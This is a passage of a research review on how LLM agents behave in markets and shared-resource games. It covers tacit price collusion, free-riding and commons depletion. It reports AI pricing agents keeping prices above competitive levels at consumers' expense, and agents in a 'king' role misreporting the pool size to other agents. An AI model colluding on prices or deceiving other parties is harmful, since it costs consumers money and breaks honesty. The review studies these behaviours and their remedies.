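| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program with learning off | 1.51 | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

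The pairs with a Q-learning program never settled, so their figures are the lowest price in the last round.

Theory predicted the direction of the first four results. Prices stay high only if both sellers are patient enough and each expects the other to notice an undercut. In the pricing game, the threshold for the discount factor is 7/12 if the rival is certain to detect an undercut, and it rises to 7/(7 + 5ρ) if the rival detects it with probability ρ. The threshold is about 0.74 at ρ = 0.5 and reaches 1 at ρ = 0, where no amount of patience is enough.

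The theory was less successful at predicting the size of the effects. A myopic seller always undercuts, so the model that Keppo and colleagues used predicts a price of 1.47 when one seller is myopic, but the average was 1.62. Part of this gap may arise without collusion, because the patient seller gains by keeping its price high even if its rival always chooses the most profitable price for the current round. If the patient seller charges 1.65, as it did in one typical run, the myopic seller's best response is about 1.55, and the patient seller earns about 0.237, compared with 0.223 if both charged 1.47.

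The theory made no prediction about model size. A large model paired with a small one took an average of 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two large models, but both pairings reached almost the same price. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the large model kept its price fairly steady while the small one tried different prices and eventually followed.

### More than two sellers

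Keppo and colleagues also tested groups of three, four and five patient agents and reported prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level. They measured all three against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under the demand formula, the competitive price falls and the monopoly price rises as the number of sellers grows, so the reported percentages understate how far prices were above the competitive level.

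| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above the competitive price for that market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

With three sellers, the price reached the monopoly level almost exactly. With four, it was still well above the competitive level but took 542 rounds to settle. With five, prices never settled, so the figure given is again the lowest price in the last round. Economists have long expected collusion to become harder with more sellers, and the results for three or more sellers are consistent with this.

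In theory, the five sellers were patient enough to hold the monopoly price. The discount factor needed to sustain it rises from about 0.4 with two sellers to about 0.6 with five, still far below their 0.95, so the usual explanation, that more sellers need more patience, does not fit. They more likely failed because they could not settle on a common price, which the threshold does not take into account.

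A smaller experiment repeated the main comparisons with GPT-5-mini, using five runs for each. Differences in patience and data again lowered prices, but the price levels make little sense for rational sellers. Two patient agents charged an average of 2.31, so far above the monopoly price that each would earn only about 0.24 per round. Two myopic agents charged 1.05, at which each would earn about 0.02. At 1.47, each would have earned ten times as much. An analyst could have used the equilibrium model to predict which pair would charge more, but not their actual prices.

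### Four companies' models in one market

Sellers may also buy their agents from different AI companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in the same kind of market, using the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with their reasoning reduced to a minimum. Lee ran each combination 20 times and measured the sellers' profit on a scale from 0% (the competitive profit) to 100% (the monopoly profit).

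Markets with only Claude agents captured 79%, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents scored −15%, because their prices in most runs drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers left. In four of the 20 Gemini runs, all the agents kept their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but any of them could have earned more by charging less.

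Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Two Gemini and two Claude agents captured 92%, more than either model did alone, whereas one agent of each kind captured only 2% on average. With 20 runs per combination, many individual differences could be due to chance. Stability showed the clearest pattern, as only 11 of 100 runs with GPT agents settled, compared with 102 of 120 without them.

In Lee's data, Gemini and Claude agents cut their prices after about half of new undercuts during the first 30 rounds, but after only about a fifth of them in later rounds. DeepSeek agents took advantage of this. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the DeepSeek agents charged an average of 1.79, compared with 1.85 for the Gemini agents, and earned more for as long as the run lasted. The leaders may have kept their prices high to avoid a price war, as in the GPT-4 experiment, but their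 rivals could undercut them with little risk of retaliation.

### What the agent sees

Bichler and colleagues found that one model, Gemini 3 Flash, could price like a cartel or like a competitor depending on how a seller deployed it. One version of the agent read the raw record of past rounds, including its rival's prices, and set a single price every round. Another read a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds and assigned a probability to each allowed price. The program then drew prices using those probabilities until the next update. With identical goods, two agents of the first type kept prices high and left consumers 15% of the gains from trade. When both agents were of the second type, prices fell to near cost and consumers received 95% of the gains.

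The researchers changed one feature at a time in the market with differentiated goods, running each version five times, to find out which difference mattered. Agents that gave probabilities but still saw the raw record kept prices at the monopoly level. Either hiding the rival's prices or replacing the record with a summary roughly halved the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive price. In the full second version, prices were 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. What the agent saw affected prices much more than whether it gave a single price or probabilities.

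The agents' notes changed too. With raw records and visible prices, at least 96% of the notes discussed the rival, but with summaries and hidden prices at most 6% did. An agent that does not consider its rival cannot be keeping its price high to avoid a reaction from the rival.

A long-run goal does not by itself produce high prices either. Bichler and colleagues also tested PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that explicitly maximises total reward over time. It moved towards competitive prices in five of its seven pairings with standard learning programs, as most of the regret-minimising programs did.

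### When one seller holds the price and another undercuts

Different versions of the agent sometimes fell into a pattern that Bichler and colleagues call "anchor-and-harvest". They paired an agent of the first type (A) with an agent (B) that updated every round from a summary and could not see A's price. A charged a high price, and B learned from its own sales that it could also charge a high price as long as it stayed below A's. A then lost customers, briefly cut its price below B's to win them back, and returned to its high price. B was the cheaper seller in about three-quarters of the last 100 rounds and took 71% of the profit.

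No stationary equilibrium describes this behaviour. In a stationary equilibrium, each seller has one price, or one fixed set of probabilities over prices, that it has no reason to change. Here each seller's most profitable price depends on the stage of the cycle. When A charges 0.36, B does best by charging slightly less, but A can then win all the customers by undercutting B. Once prices are low, both sellers gain if one of them restores the high price. The average price over the last 100 rounds was 0.26, but this average is a poor predictor of either seller's next price.

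A cycle can still be an equilibrium of a repeated game, as when two patient sellers take turns undercutting each other. The researchers have not tested whether this cycle is an equilibrium, and they do not claim that the agents reached one.

When B could see A's price, the cycle disappeared but the split stayed unequal. In the last 100 rounds, A always charged 0.36, while B matched it two-thirds of the time and charged 0.347 otherwise. B therefore earned ⅔ × 130 + ⅓ × 247 = 169 per round on average, and A earned ⅔ × 130 = 87. A could have earned about 206 by charging 0.347 if B had not reacted. Whether A was patient or foolish depends on how B would have reacted, which we cannot tell from the recorded prices.

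Each of these pairings ran only once, for 300 rounds, so another run might look different. In similar single runs, three agents like A kept undercutting one another and resetting their prices, but four such agents settled at a price of 0.36 and split the profit equally.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and three colleagues, which covered the period when pricing software was spreading. According to Frick, average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted the software, but did not change significantly when only one station did. The increase built up over about two years.

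We would expect this pattern if programs gradually learn not to undercut each other, and it matches the simulations in which high prices require suitable sellers on both sides. The timing is harder to explain, because the stations changed prices about once an hour. That gives about 17,500 rounds in two years, fewer than even Frick's faster programs needed. If the software learned to keep prices high, it must have learned faster than the programs in these simulations, perhaps by pooling data from many stations.

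High margins would not prove that stations punish undercutting either, because prices can rise for other reasons. Lee cites research in which one seller's faster pricing technology raised prices for everyone.

### Why the mechanism matters for the law

Lee notes that competition law generally treats high prices as illegal collusion only if the sellers have an agreement. Economists also speak of tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement, each expecting the others to respond to a price cut. Two programs that have never exchanged a message may therefore collude in the economist's sense without breaking the law. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for this reason.

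Evidence of punishment would make programs look more like a cartel, because it would show that the high price depends on a threat, but it would not by itself prove an agreement. The experiments with Q-learning show that the standard test, in which researchers force one program to undercut the other and watch how the rival responds, can suggest punishment even when no punishment deters undercutting. An authority that relied on this test might accuse companies whose programs had merely failed to learn. But customers pay the same high price in either case, so a law against agreements may not address the harm at all.

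The remedy also depends on the mechanism. If sellers fail to find profitable price cuts, more experimentation should bring prices down, as it does in Wu and Zeevi's model. If rivals' reactions deter sellers from cutting prices, hiding rivals' data may work better. The US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, takes this approach by restricting the use of competitors' nonpublic information. Keppo and colleagues regard their result on unequal data as support for such cases, but in Bichler and colleagues' experiments, an agent that could not see its rival's price still ended up charging high prices.

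Telling an agent not to collude has had mixed results. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, a short instruction brought GPT-5-mini's prices down to near cost in most pairings. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had agents choose how much of two products to make. Without intervention, the agents tended to divide the market, each specialising in one product, and half of the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban on collusion produced no reliable improvement, but severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs when a separate system monitored the market and imposed penalties under published rules.

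In Garra's study, a warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not remove the overcharge, whereas deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level. In both studies, the agents responded more reliably to a change in their payoffs than to a prohibition, as an economist would expect of rational sellers.

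## AI agents that share a resource or fund a public good

Economists use public goods games to study groups in which each member does best by contributing nothing, although all would be better off if everyone contributed. Suppose four players receive 20 units each and choose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each contributed unit returns 1.6/4 = 0.4 to its giver, so the giver loses 0.6 whatever the others do. A selfish player therefore gives nothing, and if all four are selfish, each ends with 20. If all four give everything, each ends with 32. A player who keeps everything while the others give everything ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the others end with 24 each.

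An analyst who treated the group as one player would predict full contributions, while one who treated its members as selfish players in a single round would predict none. If the game is repeated and everyone permanently stops contributing once anyone free-rides, full contributions are an equilibrium when the discount factor is at least (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 0.5, although this fails if the players know which round is last. Even in a single round, a player who values the others' gains at more than half its own should give everything, because each unit it gives adds 1.2 in total to their payoffs. People typically start by giving about half of their units, and give much less by the tenth round.

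### Free riders among reasoning models

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a language model play a similar game for 15 rounds. In each round, the agents chose between two groups and contributed up to 20 tokens to their group's pot. In one group, members could then spend a separate budget of 20 tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. Counting the separate budget, and with no rewards or punishments, each agent would earn 40 tokens per round if nobody contributed and 52 if everyone contributed everything.

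In a single round, a selfish player would never pay to punish, because the players have already made their contributions. The threat of punishment would be empty, so nobody would contribute.

| Model | Average contribution | Share of contributions of 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
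| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The first four models, which answer without reasoning at length, sustained cooperation. In the experiment on which the game was based, people gave 18.3 on average, and Llama gave about as much. People mostly used punishments, though, while every model used rewards more often.

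The conclusion that reasoning models become free riders fits the two o1 models better than o3-mini, which at medium effort contributed about half its tokens and never free-rode. More reasoning effort raised o3-mini's contributions but lowered its payoffs. At high effort, its agents would have earned about 47.5 tokens each per round without rewards or punishments, but punishment reduced each agent's payoff by more than 10 tokens per round. They earned less than a group of seven pure free riders would have. The results for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini each come from a single run.

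These models differ in many ways besides reasoning. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by using a single small model, Qwen3-8B, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the model was asked to reason step by step before choosing, its cooperation rate fell by 99 percentage points.

### Newer models

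The newest reasoning models differ too much in how often they cooperate to support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4%. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models.

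In many of the games, the players knew there would be ten rounds. Selfish players who reason backwards from the last round should never cooperate, and GPT-5 Nano almost never did. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time until the ninth, but never in the tenth. Affonso likens this to a model by the economist David Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player builds trust by cooperating and exploits it at the end.

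Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when it had nothing to gain from a good reputation. Selfish calculation cannot explain this. Concern for the other player could explain it, but Affonso acknowledges that the model may just not have reasoned backwards from the last round.

Recent models are less likely to be misunderstanding the payoffs. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) included a game in which cooperating is best for the individual as well as the group. GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet cooperated every time, while older models without reasoning did not. Better reasoning can therefore increase cooperation when cooperating is in the individual's interest.

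### Calculation, imitation, wording or training

An agent that keeps its tokens may have calculated that this gives the highest payoff, or may be repeating the textbook answer. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, models whose cooperation declined cited the Nash equilibrium much more often than models whose cooperation grew, which is compatible with both explanations. An experimenter can distinguish them by changing the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong. When Bin Tareaf removed any incentive to defect at the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, three of ten models still defected in the last round. At least some of the endgame behaviour in these small models therefore looks like imitation.

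Imitation could also explain some generosity. Bin Tareaf ran the four-player public goods game described above for ten rounds with small open models. In the first round, eight of eleven models gave about half, as people do. People usually give about 15% by the last round, but none of the models went nearly that low. Seven gave more than in the first round, three gave the same and one gave less. The models may have learned how people begin this game but not how they react to free riders.

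When Bin Tareaf let these models pay to punish one another, most of them bought punishment in nearly every run. Final contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, and the models that spent most on punishment tended to have the largest falls. Neither selfishness nor human-like generosity explains these results, since selfish players would not buy punishment in the last round and punishment usually raises contributions among people.

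Wording can matter as much as payoffs. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. No utility function over payoffs can explain that change, so a single prompt is weak evidence about such a model's preferences. The prompts in *Corrupted by Reasoning* also set the agents no goal, so Llama's large contributions do not show that it was failing to maximise its own payoff. It may have taken the group's total as its aim. (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did find the same contrast between Llama and o1-mini with a differently worded prompt.)

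*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that seven families of small open models cooperated less after the later stages of training, which are meant to make models helpful. The study compared versions trained only to predict text with versions that developers had trained further, first on example answers and then with human preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played for 200 rounds, with a stated 99% chance of another round each time. When a contributed unit returned 0.4 to its giver, the text-prediction versions contributed 57% of the time and the fully trained versions 31%.

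The text-prediction versions' higher contributions may reflect almost random choice rather than generosity, since they rose only slightly, to 60%, when the return doubled to 0.8. The fully trained versions raised their contributions from 31% to 42%, as expected of agents that weigh the cost of giving. Averaged over six games, the fully trained versions also cooperated about 11 percentage points less when they could see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two. Patient players could have sustained full cooperation in either case, so the theory does not predict this drop.

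Training still seems to matter in larger models, but its effect depends on the developer. The four larger Anthropic models in Affonso's study cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, a much narrower range than across all developers. An analyst who has measured one company's model therefore has some basis for predicting how often similar models from that company will cooperate, but little for predicting this in a competitor's model or a later generation.

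### Models told that they face themselves

The argument about copies in a prisoner's dilemma suggests that an agent might contribute more if it believed the other player would choose as it does. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models behave differently when told they are playing against themselves. Two players received 10 points per round for 20 rounds, and each contributed point returned 0.8 points to the player who gave it.

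The first study paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. The researchers told each model that it faced either "another AI agent" or, falsely, a model with its own name. When they saw their own name, all four models gave less if both players were instructed to put collective welfare first, and more if both were instructed to maximise their own payoff. GPT-4o, for example, gave 2.3 points less in the first case and 3.0 points more in the second.

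A belief that copies choose alike could explain the increase under selfish instructions, but not the decrease under collective ones. In a second study, the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped reminding models whom they were playing with and no longer asked for reasons. The differences under selfish and collective instructions shrank to less than 0.7 points and were no longer consistent in direction.

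A third study used four real copies of each model. When the models were shown their own names, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round under collective instructions, while Llama contributed less under selfish instructions. GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

Only one version of the prompt names the opponent, so the comparison changes two things at once. In its written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes treated its own name as a sign that it faced another AI instead of a person. A better control would name a different model.

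*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that models cooperated more when they were similar, in games that included a public goods game. But the players in that game saw each other's reasoning after every round, so similar models may have cooperated more because they understood each other more easily.

### Fisheries, bosses and kings

In a commons game, players take from a shared resource instead of giving to one. The best-known version for language models is GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. Its agents share a resource such as a fishery, which regrows between rounds unless they take too much. Only a small fraction of the models kept the resource going, and most failures happened because the agents did not work out the long-term effects of taking too much.

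All the agents in GovSim have equal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested eleven models in groups where one agent has more power than the others. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120, and the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. They can therefore take $60 per round in total, or $15 each, without shrinking a full pool. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves.

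Ordinary agents can take at most $30 per round. A boss has the same limit but chooses after seeing what the others took. A king also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In a final version, the king first announces the size of the pool to the others, who cannot check it. The table gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs per cell.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
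|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models, survival fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could misreport. Among the models in the table, kings gave a false figure in 94% of the rounds played.

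Selfishness alone doesn't explain why a king would empty the pool, because a selfish king who thinks ahead should usually preserve it. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes it all earns 25 and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns 5 + 15 = 20, and the pool is full again in the next round. Over 12 rounds, a king who takes $15 in each of the first 11 and everything in the last earns 11 × 20 + 25 = 245. Taking everything immediately is the better choice only if the king expects the others to empty the pool soon or has a discount factor below about 0.2.

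GPT-4o-mini's kings took an average of $72.60 in the first round, and every pool collapsed immediately. They behaved like extremely impatient players, even though the model answered correctly every time Borah asked it how much an agent could sustainably take. In the runs that GPT-4o and o3 sustained to the end, Borah shows kings who took little at first and a large share in the last round. This looks cooperative for most of the game, but a patient, selfish king would do roughly the same.

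The human experiment behind Borah's game lasted only one round, so a selfish king should have taken everything left. Human kings took $18.16 on average, which suggests some concern for the others. GPT-4o's kings took a similar amount in their first round, $17.40, but they had later rounds to consider, so their restraint is weaker evidence of concern.

When Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels, the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed, so the models were not merely reproducing stories about greedy kings.

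### Crowding into the same choice

Agents can also fail to share a resource because too many request it at once. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had agents decide each round whether to request one unit of a limited resource. An agent succeeds by requesting a unit if total requests stay within capacity, or by holding back if they exceed it. With four agents and a capacity of two, groups of smaller models such as Claude 3 Haiku exceeded capacity in 53.8% of rounds, compared with 72.5% for larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents that decided by coin toss would have exceeded it in 31.25%.

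Coin tossing is a sensible target for an engineer, but it is not what theory predicts for selfish agents. If each of the others requests with probability 0.5, a request pays off half the time and holding back only one time in eight, so every agent should request more often. In the equilibrium where all four use the same probability, each requests about 65% of the time and the system overloads in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to this figure and the larger ones well above it. (There are other equilibria, including one in which three agents always request and the system is always overloaded.)

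Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to similar reasoning. If several agents see that demand was low in the last round and all infer that it will stay low, they all make a request, and demand turns out to be high. Models with similar training are more likely to draw the same inference from the same record. But synchrony alone does not explain the overloads. Four agents that always acted together and made requests half the time would cause overloads in 50% of rounds, while four independent agents that each made requests 74% of the time would cause them in about 72%. The larger models must have made too many requests, whether or not they were synchronised.

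Prompts had a large effect too. When three agents shared a resource with a capacity of one, overloads occurred in 89% of rounds with optimistic instructions and 25% with cautious instructions. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their comparison of model sizes did not control for all such differences.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that the effect of agents' sophistication depends on how scarce the resource is. In groups of seven very small models, diversity and learning increased overloads when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and reduced them when it was higher. Much of the agents' behaviour came from code that Johnson added around the models, so the result may not carry over to agents that make their own decisions.

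*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) provides cleaner evidence of crowding, using more recently released models. In the key test, nine agents each had one job and one last chance to send it to a server. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. All nine agents saw the same evidence that A was working again after a failure. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna sent nearly every job to A, so the groups finished about six jobs and left B idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many jobs to B and finished 4.9 jobs.

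Sending every job to A is not an equilibrium, because if the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a 6/9 chance of success at A and is certain to succeed at B. If the agents knew how many jobs remained, then in the equilibrium where all use the same probabilities, each would choose A 81% of the time, and they would finish 7.3 jobs on average. Ezaki and colleagues did not originally tell the agents this number, but when they did, Haiku still always chose A. Neither selfishness nor generosity explains this, because an agent that switched to B would have helped both itself and the others.

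The agents received identical prompts, and every model except Gemini made nearly the same choice every time. The agents could not see one another's choices, so they were not copying one another. Sol and Opus had this problem even though they reasoned before they answered.

Some models did better when their agents' prompts differed. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. When every agent in a group saw a different number, Sol's groups finished 7.25 jobs on average, up from 6.00 without numbers. When all nine agents saw the same number, the average fell to 5.12, because some groups switched to B together. Gemini also did best with different numbers, but Haiku kept choosing A. Even for the models that responded, the split between the servers still depended partly on chance, so a group that must fill both servers every time needs someone to assign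 the jobs.
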